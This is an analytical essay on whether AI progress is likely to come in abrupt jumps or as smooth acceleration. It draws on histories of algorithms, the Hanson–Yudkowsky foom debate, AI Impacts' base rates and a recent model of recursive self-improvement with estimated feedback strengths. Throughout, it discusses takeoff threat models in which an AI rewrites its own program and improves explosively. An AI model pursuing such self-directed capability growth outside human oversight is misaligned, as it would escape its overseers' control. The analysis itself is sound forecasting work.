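| Satisfiability solver | 2025 winner | 13 more problems | Better constant and code | Self-reported |
| Small-model training code | Anthropic's starting program | 52× | Mostly better code | Self-reported |

The only clearly new method gained just 2%, while the fast Fourier transform reduced the work 630-fold at 8,192 points. The largest gain came from a program that its owners had left easy to improve. But people chose these tasks because they could be scored well automatically, so the results are better evidence of what such searches are suited to than of what AI systems can invent. OpenAI's manuscripts would be much stronger evidence of original ideas if they survive review.

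### Many small steps in a short time

Incremental tuning could produce a large advance if it happened fast enough. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from incremental work that Claude already does well.

A field that improves by 20% a year gains a factor of 6.2 in ten years. About 140 improvements of 1.3% each, the average size of recent records in the training contest, would give the same factor. An AI system that found one every day would give the field ten years of progress in less than five months. A graph with one point a year would show a jump of more than nine years, although no single step was large. SATLUTION is a small example: its 70 rounds gained perhaps a year's progress with only about 70 hours of performance testing, plus the time for writing and checking code.

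This argument holds only if the improvements continue. SATLUTION's gains shrank after the first few rounds, and more than forty years of work on the fast Fourier transform removed only about a quarter of its arithmetic. Tuning one part of a system also has a limited effect on the whole. The figures for the Gemini kernel imply that it took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. At Anthropic, human code review has similarly become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

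The time each test takes matters just as much. If confirming each improvement required a month-long training run, testing 140 of them one after another would take almost 12 years, which is slower than the old trend. Testing many at once would help, but improvements found separately often overlap, as they did in Gundlach's ablations.

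## The dispute over abrupt AI progress

Some people who predict abrupt AI progress expect a jump, meaning a single advance far above the earlier trend. Others expect the trend itself to become very fast, with each step only slightly quicker than the last.

In a field that improves by 20% a year, or about 1.5% a month, a tenfold breakthrough would equal 12.6 years of progress at once, and the field might then return to its old pace. If instead nobody made a breakthrough but the monthly rate rose by a tenth every month, the field would be improving by more than 50% a month after three years, and would have made as much progress as about 25 years at the old rate. A graph with one point every three years would show a jump in both cases. With monthly data, the acceleration would be obvious within a year or so, but the breakthrough would still come without warning.

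### A few deep insights or many small ones

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, have argued about abrupt AI progress since at least 1998. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message from that year, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes a test Hanson had proposed. If most AI progress came from "a half dozen big win insights", someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But AI programmers need years of reading and experience, so Hanson inferred that small insights matter a great deal.

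Yudkowsky responded by citing a biological study in which the mutations behind evolutionary adaptation fitted an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, the largest tenth of the steps account for about a third of the total, which is between the two positions. Steps in the contest to train a small language model were more uneven. The five largest of about 80 steps produced 45% of the log gain, whereas an exponential distribution would give 23%.

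*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records the main exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and their in-person debate in 2011. ("Foom" refers to an AI improving itself extremely fast.) Yudkowsky expected abrupt progress in both senses. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he describes an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He thought a project with such an insight into intelligence could get far ahead of its rivals quickly.

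He also argued that a very regular process can start to behave differently when it crosses a threshold. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi's team reached a k of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 rounds of splitting, which took two minutes. With a k of 0.9994, about a tenth of a percent lower, the reaction would have died away.

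*Hard Takeoff* (2008) applies this idea to an AI that rewrites its own program. If outside researchers improve an AI at a constant rate m, its ability after time t is y = mt. If the AI improves itself, and does so faster as its ability grows, then dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. Yudkowsky thought real growth was unlikely to follow such a steady curve. Either improvements would fail to produce further improvements and progress would die out, or progress would explode. Only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would give a gradual rise.

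A commenter replied that m can have any value, so the equation can't be used to tell fast growth from slow unless someone estimates m. Yudkowsky countered that only a small part of all possible speeds would seem gradual to people. But the possible speeds are not equally likely. Another commenter pointed out that people would do the early work on such an AI, perhaps for many years, so its progress would at first be tied to human timescales.

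Yudkowsky accepted that most self-improving programs soon stop improving. His example in *Sustained Strong Recursion* is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. An optimizing compiler can translate itself and then run faster, but the faster version produces the same instructions as before, so translating itself again makes it no faster.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson asked how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He thought large ones were rare, because studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. Because intelligence covers so many tasks, he expected it to depend mainly on a vast store of specific knowledge. He also thought most AI successes came when cheaper hardware let people use old methods more intensively.

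Neither man has been entirely right. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to give a computer a large body of everyday knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, judges that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, because modern AI systems don't need it. Hanson's point about hardware has held up better, since much of the Transformer's measured advantage appears only in large training runs. But LSTMs would have gained much less from the same hardware, so the new method mattered too.

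According to AI Impacts, Hanson has said that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. The FFT is an obvious candidate, but it speeds up only one task. If a system divided its time equally among 100 tasks and one became 630 times faster, the total time would fall by only about 1%.

### The base rate for jumps

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for expecting a jump in progress around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. AI Impacts found none of them convincing. It therefore thinks a large jump is no more likely for AGI than for any other technology, and it says such jumps are extremely rare, though it considers the question open.

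In most of its replies, the feature that supposedly makes AGI special turns out to be common among technologies that improved gradually. For example, a company with one AGI system can cheaply make many copies. A company can also cheaply copy a new audio player, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse one. Feedback loops are also common, but very few become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else.

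Yudkowsky took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a slight hint that a few final changes to a mind can make an enormous difference. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so human evolution doesn't show how abruptly those abilities would improve if someone were trying to improve them. Hanson attributes the gap to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough language to pass on what it learns.

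The replies that rely on the base rate depend on how accurate that rate is. AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote the assessment. Its later survey found 88, though it examined trends chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Also, even if a jump is very unlikely in any one year, it can be fairly likely at some point in a technology's history.

The assessment also excludes the first progress on a new measure, because any increase from zero is infinitely large compared with the past. AI Impacts argues that this omission matters little, because a first AGI system that could transform the economy would also cause a jump in some older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

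### Practical problem sizes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the history of algorithms to argue that AI progress will be smooth. He guesses that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on problems people care about, and less on the problems they care about most. He thinks that in fields such as graph algorithms and constraint satisfaction, people find a fairly good method quickly and then improve it slowly. He measures performance at problem sizes that ordinary computers can handle, and says he doesn't know the subject deeply.

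He allows for exceptions. Suppose the best fast algorithm for a problem guarantees a result 87% as good as the ideal, and someone finds one that guarantees 92%. A user who needs 90% can now switch from a much slower method and get an enormous speedup, while a user who needs only 80% gets none.

The FFT counts against Christiano's 10% figure, because it supplied most of the improvement in Fourier calculations and arrived as a jump in practical calculation, though people remember it partly because it was exceptional. The number field sieve also seems to contradict the figure, since it supplied roughly half of the savings from methods and software in factoring, but its advantage built up gradually.

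One critic offered sorting as a counterexample. Insertion sort puts each item into its place in a sorted list, and takes about 250,000 comparisons for 1,000 items in random order. Merge sort, which sorts two halves and then combines them, takes at most about 10,000. Insertion sort therefore needs about 25 times as many comparisons as merge sort for 1,000 items, and about 12,500 times as many for a million.

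The history of sorting is less dramatic than these numbers. Operators on the 1890 US census already used radix sorting, another efficient method, on electromechanical equipment. In 1945, John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort. Fast sorting was available from the start of electronic computing, so it did not interrupt a long trend of slow sorting. The critic largely conceded that performance improves more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes work. But the critic asked whether AI already has its fairly good method. If it doesn't, the quick early rise that Christiano describes may still be ahead.

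Other critics point to how cars replaced horses. Breeders had made horses steadily faster, and an investor who extrapolated that progress would have missed the change. Christiano replies that a technology that improves faster usually starts out worse. He argues that there were many bad cars before there were good ones, so people switched when cars and horses were about equal, and progress sped up afterward. His critics answer that people invest little in a method while it is worse, which leaves room for very rapid improvement once they switch.

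Progress in factoring followed Christiano's pattern. Stockfish's adoption of a neural network was closer to his critics' pattern, because the network had matured outside the project and was already far stronger than the old evaluation function when Stockfish adopted it. Even so, the improvement equaled only about two years of ordinary progress.

Both sides can easily choose measures that favor their view, so a prediction is a better test when it names the measure in advance. One critic complains that someone can always find a measure, group and period for which progress looks like a straight line. For example, Go programs may have improved smoothly inside DeepMind while outsiders saw only a few sudden victories.

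### Reaching the ceiling quickly

Steven Byrnes also thinks that people soon find most of what a given method can do, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts two views of machine learning. In the first, researchers quickly approach the maximum efficiency that their method, data and hardware allow. In the second, each method has a huge number of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency many times over.

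Byrnes favors the first view. It suggests slow progress while a method stays the same, but it also means a new kind of AI might need little tuning to reach its full strength. If that strength were superhuman, the change would be sudden. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to arrive and to need far less data and computing power than language models, so researchers could test improvements faster.

His evidence, which he doesn't consider strong, is the modest gain he sees from better core learning methods since the Transformer. Support from other fields is mixed. Contestants made the small training program 15 times faster in the first eight months and only about 2.3 times faster in the next 17, as one would expect near a limit. But much of the early gain came from applying published research, and a truly new method might have no such research to draw on. The FFT also achieved most of its possible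 savings in arithmetic from the start.

The simplex method is a strong counterexample. It seemed to have little room left for improvement in the mid-1980s, but tuning then made it thousands of times faster. Satisfiability solvers likewise kept improving for two decades after Chaff. So a field can seem close to its ceiling when it is far below it. Byrnes's conclusion also depends on how good the new method is before tuning. If it starts out weak and improves quickly, people might have months or years to notice it.

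### What carries over from older algorithms

Smooth past progress is fair evidence that AI systems' scores on established tests will also rise smoothly, at least when many groups compete and can copy one another. Factoring records and chess ratings stayed close to their trends through major changes of method. But smooth progress in one measure can produce a sharp change in another. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.9% on 90%. It would be hard to tell from a smooth record of per-step accuracy when the system became useful.

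Some breakthroughs, such as the number field sieve and, by Byrnes's account, the Chinchilla correction, came into use at about the time hardware made them worthwhile, so their initial advantage was small. But the FFT and cutting planes came into use late for reasons other than hardware, and the Transformer seems to have arrived long after hardware had reached its crossover size. Such delays make a jump larger. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a Transformer first invented in 2021 would have brought an initial gain of about 540× instead of 77×.

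*Hard Takeoff* makes a similar argument about AI as a whole. Yudkowsky thought that computers had become much faster than AI theory could make use of, so getting the theory right could produce a huge, sudden advance. This is the reverse of a latent idea, which is known before the hardware is good enough to use it. Since then, companies have built enormous data centers for AI. A new method would have to compete with the capable AI systems on that hardware, which makes a jump less likely. But a much more efficient method would also have far more hardware to run on.

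Heavy investment may also remove jumps in cost-effectiveness. In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts, guns become 100 times more useful once their bullets travel just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed. The guns would then be much better but also much more expensive, so cost-effectiveness would hardly jump, although bullet speed might. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness didn't obviously jump.

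Investment prevents jumps in progress only if investors can see the possible gains and know how to pursue them. Cooley initially put the FFT aside because he didn't see its significance, and the success of the linear programming solvers of the 1970s led to stagnation. Investors can therefore use up the foreseeable gains from popular methods while people neglect better ones. A sudden increase in spending could also cause a jump, but the increase would have to be vast. The compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, so a secret project with 10,000 times as much compute as its rivals would be only about six years ahead of that trend.

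The weakest inference is from faster methods for mathematical tasks with fixed answers to gains in general capability. A Fourier transform has a definite result, so we can compare methods for computing it by counting their steps. Nobody knows how few steps general capability needs, and people disagree about how to measure that capability. A system can also become more capable by learning more, without calculating any faster. The history of algorithms is a much better guide to the fixed calculations inside AI software, such as matrix multiplication.

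The difference between fixed tasks and AI capability doesn't clearly favor either side. Many fixed tasks have a known limit, and nobody has shown a similar limit for AI capability. But an ability that depends on many separate skills is less likely to jump because of one new method.

### When AI does the research

None of these older algorithms helped invent its successor, but the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that AI could. As Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better one, and so on. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

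In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues argue that progress would slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI systems improved, even if those systems did all the research. They also work out the conditions under which progress would accelerate without more human researchers or more computing.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when training needs half as much compute to reach the same capability. Three elasticities matter, each being the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

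- s is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, apart from any help from AI.
- p is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new improvements.
- q is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

Progress accelerates if

s + pq > 1.

Suppose s is 0.4 and AI gives no help. When A doubles, yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32. It would have to double to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so growth slows by about a third. If AI adds a pq of 0.7 to the exponent, yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14, and growth speeds up by about 7%.

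Yudkowsky's "exactly right" law corresponds to a sum of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. A sum of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but values near it give similar growth for years. If efficiency starts by tripling every year and the sum is 1.1, the growth rate takes about four and a half years to double. If the sum is 0.9, the growth rate takes about nine years to halve. With a sum of 1.5, by contrast, the growth rate doubles in 11 months.

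If the sum stayed above 1, the formula would give infinite efficiency after twice the time the growth rate takes to first double. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticities would more likely change as progress ran into bottlenecks.

### Evidence from older software, and the bottlenecks

Without AI researchers, progress would accelerate only if s alone were above 1, and s is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies of software and AI algorithms by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), which likewise find no acceleration without additional feedback. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's own contribution.

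Records from older fields can still help estimate whether that contribution would be enough. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubled the effective research effort, an r above 1 would make progress accelerate.

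Benchmarks show how fast programs improved, but rarely how much work people put in. Linear programming software improved by about 12% a year from 2001 to 2020. If research effort grew by 5% a year, r was 2.3, and automated research would have accelerated. If effort grew by 20% a year, r was 0.6, and progress would have slowed. Even with good data on speedups, a different estimate of the number of researchers can reverse the conclusion.

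Better software might also be of little use without more computing for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this objection in 2025. A fixed supply of computing need not hold AI researchers back if they can replace experiments with careful reasoning, but if every idea needs a large test, adding researchers will only lengthen the wait for computing. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labor and computing to try to find out which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

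AI might also speed up only part of the work, and the other parts would then limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce brief growth spurts. In a METR study based on the small-model training contest, AI agents found their first speedups cheaply but almost stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contestants cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

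The findings of Gundlach and colleagues on scale raise another problem. Economists usually assume that capability C is proportional to A × T, where T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing until someone builds more computers. On this model, automated researchers with a fixed amount of hardware could invent excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

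Cunningham and colleagues reply that the problem would be less serious if researchers favored large-scale algorithms only because compute was growing. Researchers short of compute would have had little reason to look for methods that needed much more of it, and no way to test them. AI researchers with fixed hardware might similarly concentrate on methods that suit it.

The history of algorithms only partly supports this. Theorists often develop methods for problems far larger than anyone can run, as they did with fast matrix multiplication, because a proof can show that the method works. Neural network researchers have no such proofs and must run experiments, so available compute probably has more influence on what they discover.

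### How strong the loop is now

To apply the condition to current AI, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

r × u × q > 1,

where u is the effect of AI capability on research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that q is about 6.5. Acceleration then requires u to be at least 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index has to increase research effort by about 15%.

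When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and staff probably overestimated the gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

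The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps their other assumptions and varies only that rate, using estimates they list. The reported fourfold gain corresponds to a u of about 0.09.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | u needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
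| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3× (assumed by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

At Ho's rate of 10×, the same reported productivity gain would be enough for acceleration. But that rate includes better data and later stages of training, and a u of 0.09 is probably too high. At the rate for small training runs, the loop would be far too weak for acceleration. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute does, which may be wrong if the algorithms' benefits depend on scale.

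Past averages may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms haven't started improving faster to match, the return to research has fallen, but AI companies don't publish enough data for outsiders to tell whether it has.

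Even a real acceleration might be confined to AI research and similar work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to sustain a feedback loop of AI improving AI. They expect the fastest progress on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress on messier work might be much slower.
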